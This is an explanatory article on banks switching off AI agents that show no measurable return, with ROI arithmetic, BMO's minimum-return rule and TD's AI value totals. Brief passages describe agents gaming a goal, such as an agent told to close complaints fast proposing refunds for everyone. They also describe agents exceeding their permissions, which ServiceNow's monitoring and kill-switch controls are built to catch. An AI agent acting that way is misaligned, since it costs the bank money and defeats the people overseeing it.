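# Banks switching off AI agents that do not show measurable results

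## What AI agents do in banks and how their results are judged

An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. It has access to other computer systems and carries out several steps towards a goal a person has set, with little human intervention. Banks use agents to look up answers for staff, check that traders have recorded a client's details correctly, research money-laundering alerts and draft replies to customers. Every agent costs money to run and supervise. In October 2026, the Canadian newsroom The Logic reported that Canada's big banks are switching off agents that show no measurable result.

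Banks automated clerical work long before language models existed. An ordinary automation program follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as putting any payment over $10,000 in a queue for checking. It fails or stops when it meets a case the rules do not cover. A chatbot can handle a loosely worded question, but it only produces text, and the reader has to take any action that follows. An agent can take a loosely worded request and act on it in other systems. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes agents as systems that plan, reason and execute high-level goals made up of multiple tasks.

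The extra steps add a risk because an agent may do intermediate work that nobody checks, whereas at least the customer sees everything a chatbot writes. *Five questions in-house counsel should ask about agentic AI in financial services* (2025), a guide by the Canadian law firm Torys, warns that a mistake in an intermediate step can be hard to detect and can spoil everything after it.

In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating banks' claims of AI adoption sceptically, because the industry has no clear definition of agentic AI and no clear way to gauge the return on it. One bank may count a chatbot with a search function as an agent while another does not, so counts of agents are hard to compare across banks.

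### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to her bank to say that it charged her a $45 fee last month, that the fee was wrong, and that she wants the money back. An agent for fee complaints (invented here) might handle her message like this:

1. The request arrives, and the language model turns it into a short plan: find the account, find the fee, find the bank's rule for that fee.
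2. The agent fetches the records. It has permission to read the account system and the policy library, but not to change anything in either.
3. It compares the fee with the rule, drafts a reply and proposes a refund.
4. A clerk reads the draft beside the records and approves, corrects or rejects it. Only after approval does the refund go through.

Ask David, a tool for financial advisers at JPMorgan Chase, has a similar structure. *Why agentic is so hard* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025) describes a "supervisor agent" that plans how to answer an adviser's question and calls on three specialist agents. One turns the question into a database query, one retrieves information from the bank's documents, and the third uses the bank's analytics systems. When the system has low confidence in part of the answer, it brings in a human expert.

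Each bank decides when a person must check an agent's work. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, says in American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge* that every banking agent he has seen has a fixed job scope and a human manager who frequently certifies that it performs as expected. This supervision may loosen. According to The Asian Banker, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer has spoken of deploying agents in 2026 that run on their own for hours, though he also said that longer-running agents were not ready for corporate use. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Approval takes staff time, which adds to the agent's cost. Torys suggests that many organisations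 will at first find this much oversight not worth paying for in a supposedly autonomous system.

### Four things called "shutting down"

A headline about a bank shutting down or restricting AI agents can refer to any of four events with very different consequences.

**Cancelling a pilot.** A pilot is a limited trial, run before a tool takes on the bank's real work. If a bank cancels a pilot of an agent for fee complaints, the clerks who handled the complaints before the trial continue to do so. In a Cambridge survey of the financial industry that TechInformed cites, 29% of respondents were piloting agentic AI and 23% had reached the scaling stage or beyond. The research firm Gartner forecasts that 40% of agentic AI projects will end by 2027. American Banker describes these projects as being "shut down", but the Gartner analyst in the same article calls most agentic AI projects early-stage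 experiments or proofs of concept, so many of those endings would be cancelled pilots.

When a bank switches off a production agent, people or other software have to take over work the bank relies on. This is expensive if the clerks who knew how to do it have left.

A bank can replace an agent by retiring it and giving its use case (one application of AI to one piece of work) to another tool. The bank's list of agents would show a removal, but the automated work continues and may even grow.

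A bank can narrow an agent's permissions, so that it keeps running but is allowed to do less. The fee agent might still draft replies but no longer be able to propose refunds above $100. In a comment to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorgan Chase argued that controls should vary with an agent's autonomy and its connections to systems.

"Reining in" can also refer to agents that do not belong to the bank. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that five large American banks have restricted or blocked third-party agents because they have trouble telling which activity the customer authorised. *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the limit: a customer's agent may see an account but may not move money on its own. This is a security measure, unrelated to whether the banks' own agents pay for themselves.

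### Which results reach the accounts

Use is the easiest result to measure, and speed is nearly as easy. Bank of America says its new AI capabilities help more than 200,000 employees work more effectively, but that figure shows how widely the tools are used, not how much they are worth. Mousavizadeh and Ayles describe Ask David's impact in terms of speed, reporting that it takes seconds to answer questions that advisers used to pass to another team. They also report that the pilot of Amie, an assistant for bankers at the Australian bank ANZ, cut times from minutes to seconds.

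Hours saved are an estimate of the working time a tool frees. If the fee agent frees ten minutes of a clerk's hour but the bank still pays for the full hour, its expenses do not change. The freed time saves or earns money when the bank cuts overtime, leaves a vacancy unfilled, ends a contract or moves the clerk to work that brings in revenue. American Banker's *How Citi, Citizens, TD deploy AI agents without upsetting humans* reports that Citizens Bank, an American lender, has cut back on outside contractors in software engineering and contact centres instead of laying off its own staff. An accountant can identify the saving from a smaller contractor bill.

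Measuring error rates takes more work, because someone has to check a sample of cases against the right answer. A drop in errors eventually appears in the bank's accounts as smaller losses, refunds and fines.

Added revenue shows up directly in a bank's accounts, but it is hard to attribute to a particular tool. The Spanish bank BBVA says that customers who used its AI financial health tools were 40% less likely to leave and 55% more likely to buy other products than customers who did not. But customers who sign up for such tools are probably already more attached to the bank. To measure the tools' effect, BBVA would need to compare these customers with similar ones who did not have the tools, ideally chosen at random.

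Only added revenue and reduced cost go straight into a bank's accounts, and even there they are mixed with everything else, as Bank of America's figures show. The bank's finance chief, Alastair Borthwick, points to its efficiency ratio, which is expenses divided by revenue, so lower is better. Estrada (2026) reports in *Bank of America’s AI bet is starting to pay off* that the ratio fell over a year by about 360 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 59%, on quarterly revenue of about $31.6 billion. That fall is worth roughly $1.1 billion a quarter. In September 2026 the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, put the benefit of the bank's 130 to 140 AI projects at $800 million, against a cost of $400 million. If the $800 million is a yearly figure and all of it is cost the bank cut in the past year, it comes to $200 million a quarter, or less than a fifth of the improvement. Revenue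 growth and ordinary cost control would have to explain the rest.

Moynihan is unusual in giving a number. Maricic (2026), in *listen for the AI number on next week's bank calls*, reviewed 919 earnings calls by 60 large financial firms since January 2023 and found that only S&P Global gave a specific dollar figure for what AI had saved or earned it, about $9 million a year from a single tool. Maricic sells financial firms advice on AI costs, so he gains if they worry about this, but the bankers he quotes support his finding. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in June 2025 that about $2 billion of benefits paid for $2 billion of spending. Four months later, the bank's finance chief told analysts that AI savings are "hard to prove".

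Other industries also have trouble showing measurable returns from AI. In a survey by the consultancy KPMG (2026), 70% of Canadian organisations said AI was already delivering meaningful value, but 3% reported established, measurable returns.

Some banks now publish targets for AI. Société Générale expects AI to deliver up to $669 million of the $2.1 billion in savings it plans by 2029, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026). Investors can later check results against a target, but a target is different from realised value, which is added revenue or reduced cost that a bank says has already occurred.

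### The sum, and when to stop

For a single agent the calculation is short:

*Yearly net value = cases handled × gain per case − running cost − human review − cost of errors*

This example uses invented figures for the fee-complaint agent. The bank receives 60,000 complaints a year. A clerk costs $40 an hour and used to spend 12 minutes on each complaint, at a cost of $8. Now the clerk spends 5 minutes reviewing the agent's draft. The agent also gets 600 more cases wrong each year than the clerks did, and each mistake costs $300 to correct.

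| Item (invented figures) | How it arises | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' time replaced | 60,000 × $8 | +480,000 |
| Running cost | Software, computing, maintenance | −150,000 |
| Human review | 60,000 × 5 minutes at $40 an hour | −200,000 |
| Extra errors | 600 × $300 | −180,000 |
| **Net value** | | **−50,000** |

The agent saves 7,000 hours a year, even after review, but loses $50,000. This is a favourable estimate because it assumes the bank stops paying for the hours saved. If the payroll stays the same, the wage saving in the first line disappears, and so does the cost of review, because the clerks are paid either way. The loss is then $330,000, which is the running cost plus the cost of errors.

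Review is the biggest cost in the table, so the bank might have clerks check only one draft in five. Review would then cost $40,000 a year, and the agent would make $110,000 a year if no more mistakes got through than before. An extra 370 or so mistakes a year, roughly 0.6% of cases, would cancel that gain.

If the bank spent $2 million building the agent, that money should play no part in the decision to keep it or switch it off, because it is gone either way. The bank should compare the value the agent will produce from now on with what it will cost from now on, and switch it off if the cost is higher. By this rule, the bank should switch off an agent that will go on losing $50,000 a year but keep one that will make $110,000 a year, even though the second would need 18 years to earn back the $2 million and building it was a mistake.

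Future cost includes what the bank would spend to stop using the agent, such as hiring and training clerks to handle complaints again. It also includes any risk the agent carries. Torys advises financial institutions to consider retiring systems that "still carry risk but offer a dwindling benefit". If a cheaper tool could do the same job, the bank should compare the agent with that tool rather than with no tool.

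Future value is harder to judge, because it is always an estimate and some of it takes years to check. A Wells Fargo executive says in Evident's *Agentic slowdown* that a wrong decision to lend may not be discovered for five years.

An agent with no measurable result may be worthless, or the bank may never have measured it properly, and the rule doesn't help the bank decide until someone finds out which. This would be easy to test for the fee agent. The bank could send a random tenth of complaints, about 500 a month, to clerks working without the agent. After a month, it would have a good estimate of the minutes saved per case. The difference in errors is only one case in a hundred, so it would probably take several months to detect.

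## The October 2026 report on Canada's big banks

The claim that Canada's banks are switching off AI agents comes from one interview. In *Underperforming AI agents at big banks face a very human pressure*, Brownell (2026) quotes Mitch Bouchard, who runs the Canadian business of ServiceNow, as saying, "We're seeing banks turn things off." ServiceNow, a California software company, is working with the banks to assess what their agents are worth. Bouchard said the Big Five (RBC, TD, Scotiabank, BMO and CIBC) had moved on from expensive experiments and now wanted proof of their agents' value.

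That sentence doesn't name a bank or an agent, or include a number or a date. "Things" could mean production agents, pilots or other AI software. The Logic's headline, in which underperforming agents face losing their jobs, is much more definite than the quotation behind it.

### The other witnesses

Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who co-wrote the account of JPMorgan's Ask David, is co-founder of Evident Insights, a firm that tracks banks' use of AI. Only TD had put a dollar figure on what AI was currently delivering, and Mousavizadeh said in the article that she thought this was about to change because banks were starting to see which experiments would pay off. Presumably some won't, but she was predicting that banks would publish more results, which they could do without switching off any agents.

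Evident's own ranking scores banks on talent, innovation, leadership and transparency, according to *JPMorganChase still tops AI ranking as big-bank lead widens* (Crosman, 2026). A bank could do well on all four with agents that lose money, so the ranking is little help in judging whether agents produce measurable results. RBC (2026) announced that it had come third among 50 institutions, and *TD cracks global top 10 for AI again* (Chouiekh, 2026) reported that TD had returned to the top ten.

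Greg Brown, BMO's head of enterprise AI, said in an emailed statement that the bank would measure progress by the outcomes its agents deliver rather than the number it deploys, which fits the minimum return BMO sets for AI projects. He neither confirmed nor denied that BMO had switched anything off. RBC, TD and Scotiabank gave no comment by Brownell's deadline, and CIBC did not respond, so none of the five banks backs Bouchard's claim about them in the article. TD has since put its AI value for the full fiscal year at C$334 million, according to PYMNTS's *TD Bank Delivers $234 Million in AI Value During Fiscal 2026* (2026), but that total can rise whether or not the bank has retired some agents.

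The fourth source, Reuben Piryatinsky, is a consultant who works with the big banks on AI. He told Brownell that the most successful ones hold the business team, rather than the technology team, accountable for financial outcomes, have central AI standards for the whole bank, and optimise every step of a process before automating it. Less successful banks may have the same habits, so we can't conclude that these habits caused the success. Still, the first habit is directly relevant to switching agents off, because a mortgage team that pays for an agent out of its own budget has a reason to stop paying when the agent does nothing for it, while a technology team whose bosses count launches has a reason to keep it running.

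### What ServiceNow sells

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to handle internal work such as IT and HR requests. A May 2026 release describes AI Control Tower, ServiceNow's product for supervising AI (ServiceNow, 2026). AI Control Tower searches a customer's systems for AI tools, including those from other suppliers, and monitors how agents behave as they run. It also assesses agents' risks, limits which systems they can reach, and can shut down an agent that exceeds its permissions. Dashboards compare the tools' costs with their returns. One customer, India's HDFC Bank, says it uses the product to oversee every AI use case.

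On 15 October, six days before Brownell's article appeared, ServiceNow announced finer controls. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) describes a demonstration in which ServiceNow let an AI customer service agent pay refunds below $25. An $18 refund went through automatically, but the software rejected a $40 one because it was above the threshold for human review. A company can pause, restrict or deactivate an agent that exceeds its limits, and can restore it later with a recorded explanation.

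These controls are for agents that break rules. A permission check would not catch an agent that respects every limit but still loses money, as the invented fee-complaint agent did, though the dashboards might. Constellation Research's *ServiceNow Knowledge 2026* describes the measurement of agents' returns as potentially one of the most useful additions to the product. ServiceNow expected to make the new features generally available in August, so most customers would have had them for only two or three months when Bouchard spoke.

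A dashboard can also be wrong about the benefit. Computing bills are simple to add up, and Gillin reports that the product tracks spending by user and department. But logs don't show what staff would have done without the agent. To estimate that, the bank must either use a comparison group, like the random tenth of fee complaints sent to clerks working without the agent, or make an assumption.

A recent claim by ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, shows how much the assumption matters. *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* (Kobie, 2026) reports his claim that AI had spared the company from hiring 6,000 people this year. That number is the difference between the staff ServiceNow has and the staff McDermott says it would have needed without AI. Kobie points out that he did not explain the second figure, and that the company grew by fewer than 3,000 people between 2024 and 2025. If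 it would have hired 3,000 this year too, the effect would be half what he claimed.

### The company's interest

ServiceNow sells tools for finding and turning off worthless agents, so a claim that banks are getting strict about them is useful to the company. It has been making a similar pitch all year. In March it held a forum for senior leaders of Canadian banks. According to the invitation, ServiceNow's head of banking would show how American and international banks were "moving beyond pilot AI projects". The agenda listed a TD security executive as a customer speaker. In July, Moore (2026) reported in *'We have a kill switch that stops AI agents that go rogue'* that McDermott had promised to take firms "from AI chaos to AI discipline". Three months later, Bouchard also used the word "discipline" to describe the banks. In early October another ServiceNow executive said that some clients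 "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check, according to Burleigh (2026) in *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*.

The pitch seems to be attracting customers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) reports that, a week after Brownell's article, ServiceNow raised its 2026 target for the annual value of new AI contracts to $1.7 billion.

Bouchard's remark may still be true. ServiceNow also sells agents, so it has some reason not to exaggerate how many of them customers abandon. His work with the banks probably gives him a better view of their AI projects than most outsiders have. But he has a commercial reason to describe what he sees as a trend, and he gave no details that others could check.

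### Reasons to believe it anyway

The best reason is cost. The price of each case matters little in a small trial. At the fee agent's invented running cost of $2.50 a complaint, a trial on 1,000 complaints costs $2,500, while the full year's 60,000 cost $150,000. Michael Pelosi, who runs the Canadian business of the AI company Cohere, told a Montreal conference in September that many banks were now discovering how much production differs from small batches, and that cost was a particular problem. He compared it to renting an oversized house, which is affordable for a weekend but not for a year. Pelosi also sells AI models, but Stephanie Hazlewood, a senior director at RBC, broadly agreed with him at the same event. The Canadian Press' *AI finance is here, but scaling hurdles abound* (2026) reports that she said cost and security concerns had deterred banks from using AI more widely.

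Banks also routinely retire software. TD's chief AI scientist has consolidated dozens of predictive models into one, according to *#4 Maksims Volkovs drives TD Bank's AI transformation* (Egan, 2026). Those were models rather than agents, and the bank replaced them rather than giving up on the work, but an observer could still truthfully say that TD had turned off dozens of AI systems.

One strong reason for doubt, though, is that the banks may not have had many agents to switch off. In late May, Crosman (2026), in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, described TD's mortgage agent as the bank's first. In mid-October, TD announced it was expanding agents across its mortgage operations. So when Bouchard said that banks were turning things off, one of the Big Five had had agents in production for about five months and was expanding their use. Other banks may have started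 earlier. Silva (2026), in *2026 IDC FinTech Rankings*, says that agents moved into production in finance remarkably fast this year, but he bases this on entries to an awards programme, which are hardly typical.

Some of the Big Five have very likely cancelled AI pilots, and some have likely replaced older tools. It is much less certain that any of them has shut down a production agent because it showed no measurable result. A bank could settle the question by naming one such agent and saying when it stopped and who does the work now.

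### The $160 billion

Brownell cites a projection by the research firm IDC that financial services companies worldwide will spend about $160 billion on AI in 2026. Her link leads to Arrow Electronics, a technology distributor. *Desirable AI use cases among financial services customers*, by Arrow employee Bradbury (2026), gives the amount as US$109.6 billion and cites the March 2026 edition of IDC's AI spending guide.

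The two figures are probably the same amount in different currencies. Smith (2026), in *Canadian dollar extends daily winning streak as interest rate spreads narrow*, puts the US dollar at C$1.4007 on the day after Brownell's article. At that rate, IDC's projection is about C$154 billion, and a slightly weaker Canadian dollar or generous rounding would explain the remaining difference.

The growth rate is a bigger problem. Brownell writes that IDC expects spending to grow by 35.5% over the next three years, but in Bradbury's account 35.5% is the growth *per year*. The arithmetic confirms this:

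*US$109.6 billion × 1.355 × 1.355 × 1.355 ≈ US$273 billion*

Bradbury gives US$272.5 billion for 2029. Spending would grow by about 150% over the three years, more than four times the increase The Logic reported. If IDC is right, the finance industry will soon spend far more on AI, even if individual banks are getting stricter about each agent.

The projection also covers much more than agents in banks. It includes insurers, and Bradbury's examples range from claims processing to legal work. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024), which draws on an earlier edition of the guide, counts AI-enabled applications, infrastructure and related services. Readers therefore cannot work out from the projection how much the Big Five spend on agents or how much of that they get back.

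### Is it the agent or the process?

Piryatinsky warns banks that agents built to follow broken processes are "just going to create even more of a mess". If he is right, some agents that banks switch off for poor results may have little wrong with them.

Suppose the policy library in the fee-complaint example contains two versions of the rule for the $45 fee, one of them out of date. Experienced clerks know which one to ignore, although nobody has written this down. The agent uses whichever version its search finds first. When that is the old one, it drafts wrong answers faster than any clerk could. The bank notices the errors and switches the agent off. The errors then fall, which can be mistaken for proof that the agent was bad. The old rule is still in the library, where the next agent or new clerk could use it.

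In that case Piryatinsky is right, although "broken" is a little unfair to a process that worked as long as experienced people ran it. But agents can also cause trouble in a sound process. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argues that an agent may take an unexpected action in pursuit of its goal and create a vulnerability that is hard to spot at the time. The problem can compound as the agent keeps working. For instance, if the bank told the fee agent to close complaints quickly, the agent might propose a refund for everyone who asked, even with a tidy policy library, because customers who get their money back rarely write again.

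Without a test, anyone who sells or builds agents can blame every failure on the customer's process. The bank could run a fairly cheap one by mixing 100 complaints that the agent got wrong with others it got right, and giving them all to newly hired clerks who have only the agent's documents and instructions. The process is at fault if the clerks make the same mistakes, and the agent is at fault if they mostly get the answers right.

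The distinction also affects how much of a gain to credit to the agent. Suppose clearing out the old rules cuts a clerk's time on each complaint from 12 minutes to 9 and removes all 600 of the agent's extra errors. The clean-up alone saves 3,000 hours of clerks' time a year, worth $120,000. Adding the agent then replaces the remaining $360,000 of clerks' time, but running it and reviewing its drafts costs $350,000. The clean-up has turned an agent that lost $50,000 a year into one that saves a net $10,000, much as Piryatinsky would predict.

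A bank that cleaned up the process and introduced the agent at the same time would cut its costs by $130,000, and might well report the whole saving as the value of AI. Switching the agent off would raise costs by only $10,000.

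## BMO's minimum return for AI projects

BMO tries to avoid building worthless agents that it would later have to switch off by setting a minimum return for AI projects. At a New York conference in October 2025, Kristin Milchanowski, its chief AI and data officer, said her team was "not allowed" to carry out a use case that brings less than one basis point of return. *AI honeymoon is over* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025) quotes her as putting one basis point at $7.6 million in net new revenue or $3.4 million in reduced cost.

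Fourteen months earlier, BMO had described looser criteria. *From legacy to leading edge* (Aarts, 2024), an article BMO paid for, lists the bank's mandatory requirements. A project had to raise revenue or productivity, use technology compatible with the bank's systems, and pass tests for security, privacy and legal risk. Any gain, however small, could have met the first requirement.

### One basis point of what?

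Milchanowski doesn't name a ratio or a currency in the published quotation. The quotation has an ellipsis just before the two amounts, so she may have explained them on stage.

BMO probably measures the minimum return as return on equity (ROE), which is the profit left for common shareholders after tax, divided by their equity in the bank. On a web page about agents, under the heading "Focusing on ROE", BMO ties every agent deployment to "measurable business value". The measure could also be the efficiency ratio, which is expenses divided by revenue.

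Both can be tested against BMO's accounts. For the year to October 2025, BMO (2025) reported revenue of C$36,274 million, expenses of C$21,107 million, average common equity of C$78,126 million and a tax rate of 24.45%. Moving each ratio by one basis point over a year would take:

*Return on equity: 78,126 × 0.0001 = C$7.8 million after tax, or C$10.3 million before tax*

*Efficiency ratio, by cutting costs: 36,274 × 0.0001 = C$3.6 million*

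*Efficiency ratio, by adding revenue: 21,107 ÷ (0.581877 − 0.0001) − 36,274 = C$6.2 million*

| | Extra revenue | Reduced cost |
|---|---|---|
| Milchanowski's amounts, if in Canadian dollars | C$7.6m | C$3.4m |
| Milchanowski's amounts, if in US dollars | C$10.7m | C$4.8m |
| One basis point of return on equity | C$10.3m | C$10.3m |
| One basis point of the efficiency ratio | C$6.2m | C$3.6m |

Neither ratio fits both amounts in either currency. In US dollars, the revenue amount is within about 3% of what return on equity requires, but the cost amount is less than half of it. In Canadian dollars, the cost amount is close to what the efficiency ratio requires, but the revenue amount is more than a fifth too high. C$7.6 million is also almost exactly one basis point of the common equity BMO had at the end of October 2024, but this is probably a coincidence. The amount would have to be profit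 after tax, not revenue, and the $3.4 million would still be unexplained.

The gap between the two amounts makes sense if new revenue brings new costs. BMO kept about 42 cents of each dollar of revenue after expenses, before credit losses and tax. At that rate, $7.6 million of new revenue would leave about $3.2 million, close to the $3.4 million for cost cuts. Both amounts may represent roughly the same profit gain, a little under one basis point of BMO's yearly revenue. This explanation fits the amounts best, but it is a guess, because BMO does not say how it set them.

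BMO's minimum return is large for a single AI tool but tiny for the bank as a whole. At its investor day in March, BMO (2026) said AI could add over C$1 billion a year to its earnings before credit losses and tax by fiscal 2030. Reaching that target would take about 300 cost-cutting projects that only just met the minimum, so BMO presumably expects some to do far better.

No one could detect a single project's effect in the bank's overall results either. BMO (2026) reported that its return on equity, adjusted for items such as acquisition costs, rose from 11.3% to 13.3% in fiscal 2026. One basis point more or less would not be noticeable in a rise of 200, so BMO has to measure the project itself to find out whether it delivered its one basis point.

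### Before building and after launch

In American Banker's *How BMO's chief AI officer is building trust in AI models*, Milchanowski says that business leaders meet before a project starts, agree on how much the project should be worth and choose the metrics. She says this is how BMO makes sure it gets a return.

A minimum return set before building begins stops projects that are too small even by their sponsors' own estimates, when the bank has spent almost nothing on them. On its own, it does not stop a project that promises $5 million and delivers $50,000.

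A review after launch can catch that one, as well as an agent that worked well at first and then got worse, or one that costs more to run than expected. By then, though, the bank has paid to build the agent, and the people judging it may be the ones who asked for it. A review also can't find the good agents that the bank refused to build.

Milchanowski says each BMO agent has a "performance evaluation", which she compares to a child's report card, to check that it still produces the output the bank expected. Her interviewer asked whether BMO puts an agent out of commission if it gets a bad grade. She said there were many options, but the one she described was to repair the agent. People take over the work, her team retrains the model or fixes the broken step, and the agent goes back online.

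BMO's routine, as described, includes temporarily stopping an agent for poor output, but not for poor returns. An agent could get an A on this report card and still lose money if its answers were right but cost more than the clerks' time they saved.

BMO has other measures that are more closely tied to financial results. Kitts describes "outcome attribution scores" in *How BMO turns human-centred AI into competitive advantage*, an article for an AI institute that BMO sponsors. The scores are meant to show whether an improvement came from people, AI or both. Kitts doesn't explain how BMO calculates them, but if it uses a comparison group, they could show how much of a gain to credit to an agent.

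*Rise of AI managers* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025) describes a less useful measure, the "human-to-agent ratio", which is the number of agents each employee uses. An employee can improve it by delegating work to agents that save nothing. The ratio also fits badly with Greg Brown's later statement that BMO would judge its progress by outcomes rather than by the number of agents.

BMO would be wrong to apply the same minimum to agents it has already built. If an agent it expected to save $4 million a year saves only $1 million after running costs, switching it off would lose BMO $1 million a year. BMO should find out why the forecast was so bad, and perhaps trust that team's next forecast less.

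### Small tools and hopeful forecasts

The hypothetical fee-complaint agent made $110,000 a year once clerks checked only one draft in five. BMO's rule would exclude it and 30 others like it, even though the 31 together would be worth as much as one project that barely meets the minimum.

The rule, as Milchanowski stated it, also sets a minimum gain without accounting for the effort required. If two engineers can spend a month building a tool worth $500,000 a year, that is a much better use of their time than joining a team of 20 that needs a year to build one worth $4 million.

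Some benefits don't fit either amount. American Banker's *#39 Kristin Milchanowski's AI for All initiative* reports that Milchanowski has prioritized AI tied to risk reduction as well as to revenue and efficiency. For example, BMO uses agents against money laundering. A tool that makes a huge fine less likely may be well worth having, but in most years there would have been no fine anyway, so the accounts would show no reduction in cost. BMO could estimate the benefit by multiplying the fine by the fall in its probability, though both numbers would be very rough.

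The minimum also gives a team whose honest forecast is $3 million a reason to raise it by $400,000. But even if nobody cheats, the forecasts of approved projects will tend to be too high. Suppose 20 proposals are each really worth $3 million a year, and the teams' honest forecasts are spread evenly between $2 million and $4 million. About six forecasts will be above $3.4 million. BMO builds those six projects, expects an average of $3.7 million a year from each, and gets $3 million. All six miss the minimum, even though they are worth as much as the 14 BMO rejected. BMO approved them only because their forecasts happened to be too high.

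The counterargument is that banks waste a lot of effort on small things. Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's technology chief, told the same New York conference that some ideas "try to optimize two minutes in an eight hour process" and cost millions. Small agents also have fixed costs, because each one needs security tests, a legal review, monitoring and someone accountable for it. If these added $120,000 a year for each of the 31 fee agents, all of them would lose money.

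This is a good argument for a central team like Milchanowski's, which probably gets more requests than it can handle. It is weaker for simple tools that staff can build themselves on systems the bank has already checked. BMO seems to allow some of these tools. Kitts describes events where employees build prototypes and the bank funds the successful ones, but it isn't clear whether these prototypes must also meet the minimum return.

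### Aura

BMO launched Aura in 2026, after Milchanowski had described the rule, so the project probably had to meet it. Aura helps underwriters, the employees who assess whether a business should get a loan. It collects information about the business from several of the bank's systems and drafts commentary for the main sections of the credit assessment, which underwriters used to write from scratch. They check and correct the draft and remain responsible for the analysis and the decision. BMO's *Aura* (2026), a web page updated in August, says the tool has moved from testing into some of the bank's commercial underwriting.

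The page links Aura to a goal of cutting underwriting time by about half by fiscal 2028. But Sharon Haward-Laird, who runs BMO's Canadian commercial banking, announced that goal at the investor day as part of a lending overhaul that also includes a simpler range of products, more self-service and new pricing tools. If BMO reaches the goal, it will still have to work out how much of the improvement came from Aura, because the simpler products might have saved some of the time without any AI.

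So far, BMO has mostly reported how much its staff use AI. On the August page, it repeats Haward-Laird's statement from March that 95% of her teams use AI daily, but gives no figure for the time Aura has saved. It also doesn't say how long underwriting took before Aura, or whether "underwriting time" means hours of work or days the client waits. If a file spends nine days in a queue and one day on an underwriter's desk, BMO could halve the client's wait by shortening the queue, without reducing the underwriter's work.

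In December, BMO cited an agentic tool for credit card servicing as another example of progress. BNN Bloomberg's *Big Five banks leaning into AI while reporting higher Q4 profits* (2026) reports that BMO said the tool was reducing call times, which is again a measure of speed.

Time saved counts toward a minimum return in dollars only if the bank turns it into money, which BMO could do by paying for fewer hours. If an underwriter costs C$150,000 a year (an invented figure), C$3.4 million would cover about 23 underwriters for a year. To save that much, Aura would have to halve the work of about 45 underwriters, and BMO would have to stop paying for the hours it no longer needed. That sounds achievable for a business with 34,000 commercial clients.

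But it means fewer jobs, or at least fewer new ones, and Milchanowski objects to layoffs, as Crosman (2026) reported in June in *'It's lazy:' BMO's Milchanowski on AI-related layoffs*. BMO could still save money without them by leaving vacancies unfilled or spending less on contractors. BMO has also cut jobs. At the investor day, its chief executive mentioned a severance charge for early 2026, though he didn't link it to AI.

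Haward-Laird seems to be aiming for revenue instead. She wants bankers to spend the time they save on winning clients, and she is adding close to 300 frontline employees over three years. Her business brings in about C$3.5 billion a year, so an extra C$7.6 million would increase that by only 0.2%. Faster answers could easily bring in that much from companies that would otherwise borrow elsewhere.

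It would be very hard to prove, however, because the business's revenue has grown by 9% a year, and at that rate it adds C$7.6 million about every nine days. BMO would have a much better chance of seeing Aura's effect if it gave the tool to randomly chosen underwriting teams a few months before the others, then compared the hours each group spent per file and the share of loan offers clients accepted.

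It would also need to keep monitoring the loans. Haward-Laird's business has C$120 billion of them, an average of about C$3.5 million per client. If a mistake in one of Aura's drafts led an underwriter to approve a loan of that size, and the client repaid none of it, BMO would lose more than the C$3.4 million a year that a cost-cutting project has to save.

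## TD, RBC and CIBC: what AI earns, saves and costs

BMO sets a minimum return for each AI project, whereas TD publishes a yearly total, which it calls AI value, for all its AI. For fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 October, the total was C$334 million, above the target of C$200 million.

At TD's investor day in September 2025, chief executive Raymond Chun set a target of C$1 billion a year from AI, half from "revenue uplift" and half from cost savings (TD Bank Group, *Investor Day 2025 Conference Call Transcript*, 2025). The even split applies only to the target, so the C$334 million may be divided quite differently.

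TD's C$1 billion target counts C$500 million of new revenue and C$500 million of saved costs equally, but new revenue brings new costs, as it does at BMO. In August, TD's finance chief put its expenses at 55.2% of revenue, excluding insurance claims, according to *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At that rate, TD would keep about C$224 million of the new revenue, so reaching the target would add about C$724 million to profit before credit losses and tax.

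When Chun set the target, he didn't mention subtracting what the AI costs. He said that 2,500 scientists, engineers, analysts and other experts were building TD's platforms and applications. If each cost C$150,000 a year (an invented figure), the total would be C$375 million, more than the AI value for fiscal 2026. The net gain could therefore be far below C$334 million. That doesn't necessarily mean TD loses money on AI, because some of these people are building tools that will pay off in later years, and some probably spend part of their time on other work.

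Even at face value, C$334 million is small for a bank of TD's size. TD earned C$12.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to TD Bank Group's *Earnings News Release* (2026), and another C$4.2 billion in the fourth quarter, according to The Canadian Press' *TD raises dividend, reports $4.20B Q4 profit* (2026). If the whole C$334 million were extra profit, taxed at 25%, AI would account for about 1.5% of the year's after-tax profit. The C$334 million is also about 0.5% of TD's adjusted revenue for fiscal 2025, which was C$61.8 billion according to TD Bank Group's *Group President and CEO’s Message*.

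### A very good last quarter

TD reports AI value as a running total for the year, so each quarter's amount is that quarter's total minus the previous one. The half-year total comes from the website Catenaa, and the nine-month total of C$195 million comes from PYMNTS's *TD Bank Unlocks $141 Million in AI Value Months Ahead of Schedule* (2026).

| Period | AI value |
|---|---|
| First half of fiscal 2026 | C$145 million |
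| Third quarter | C$50 million |
| Fourth quarter | C$139 million |
| **Fiscal 2026** | **C$334 million** |

TD added nearly three times as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. That could simply be because it launched tools throughout the year and had more of them running by the end.

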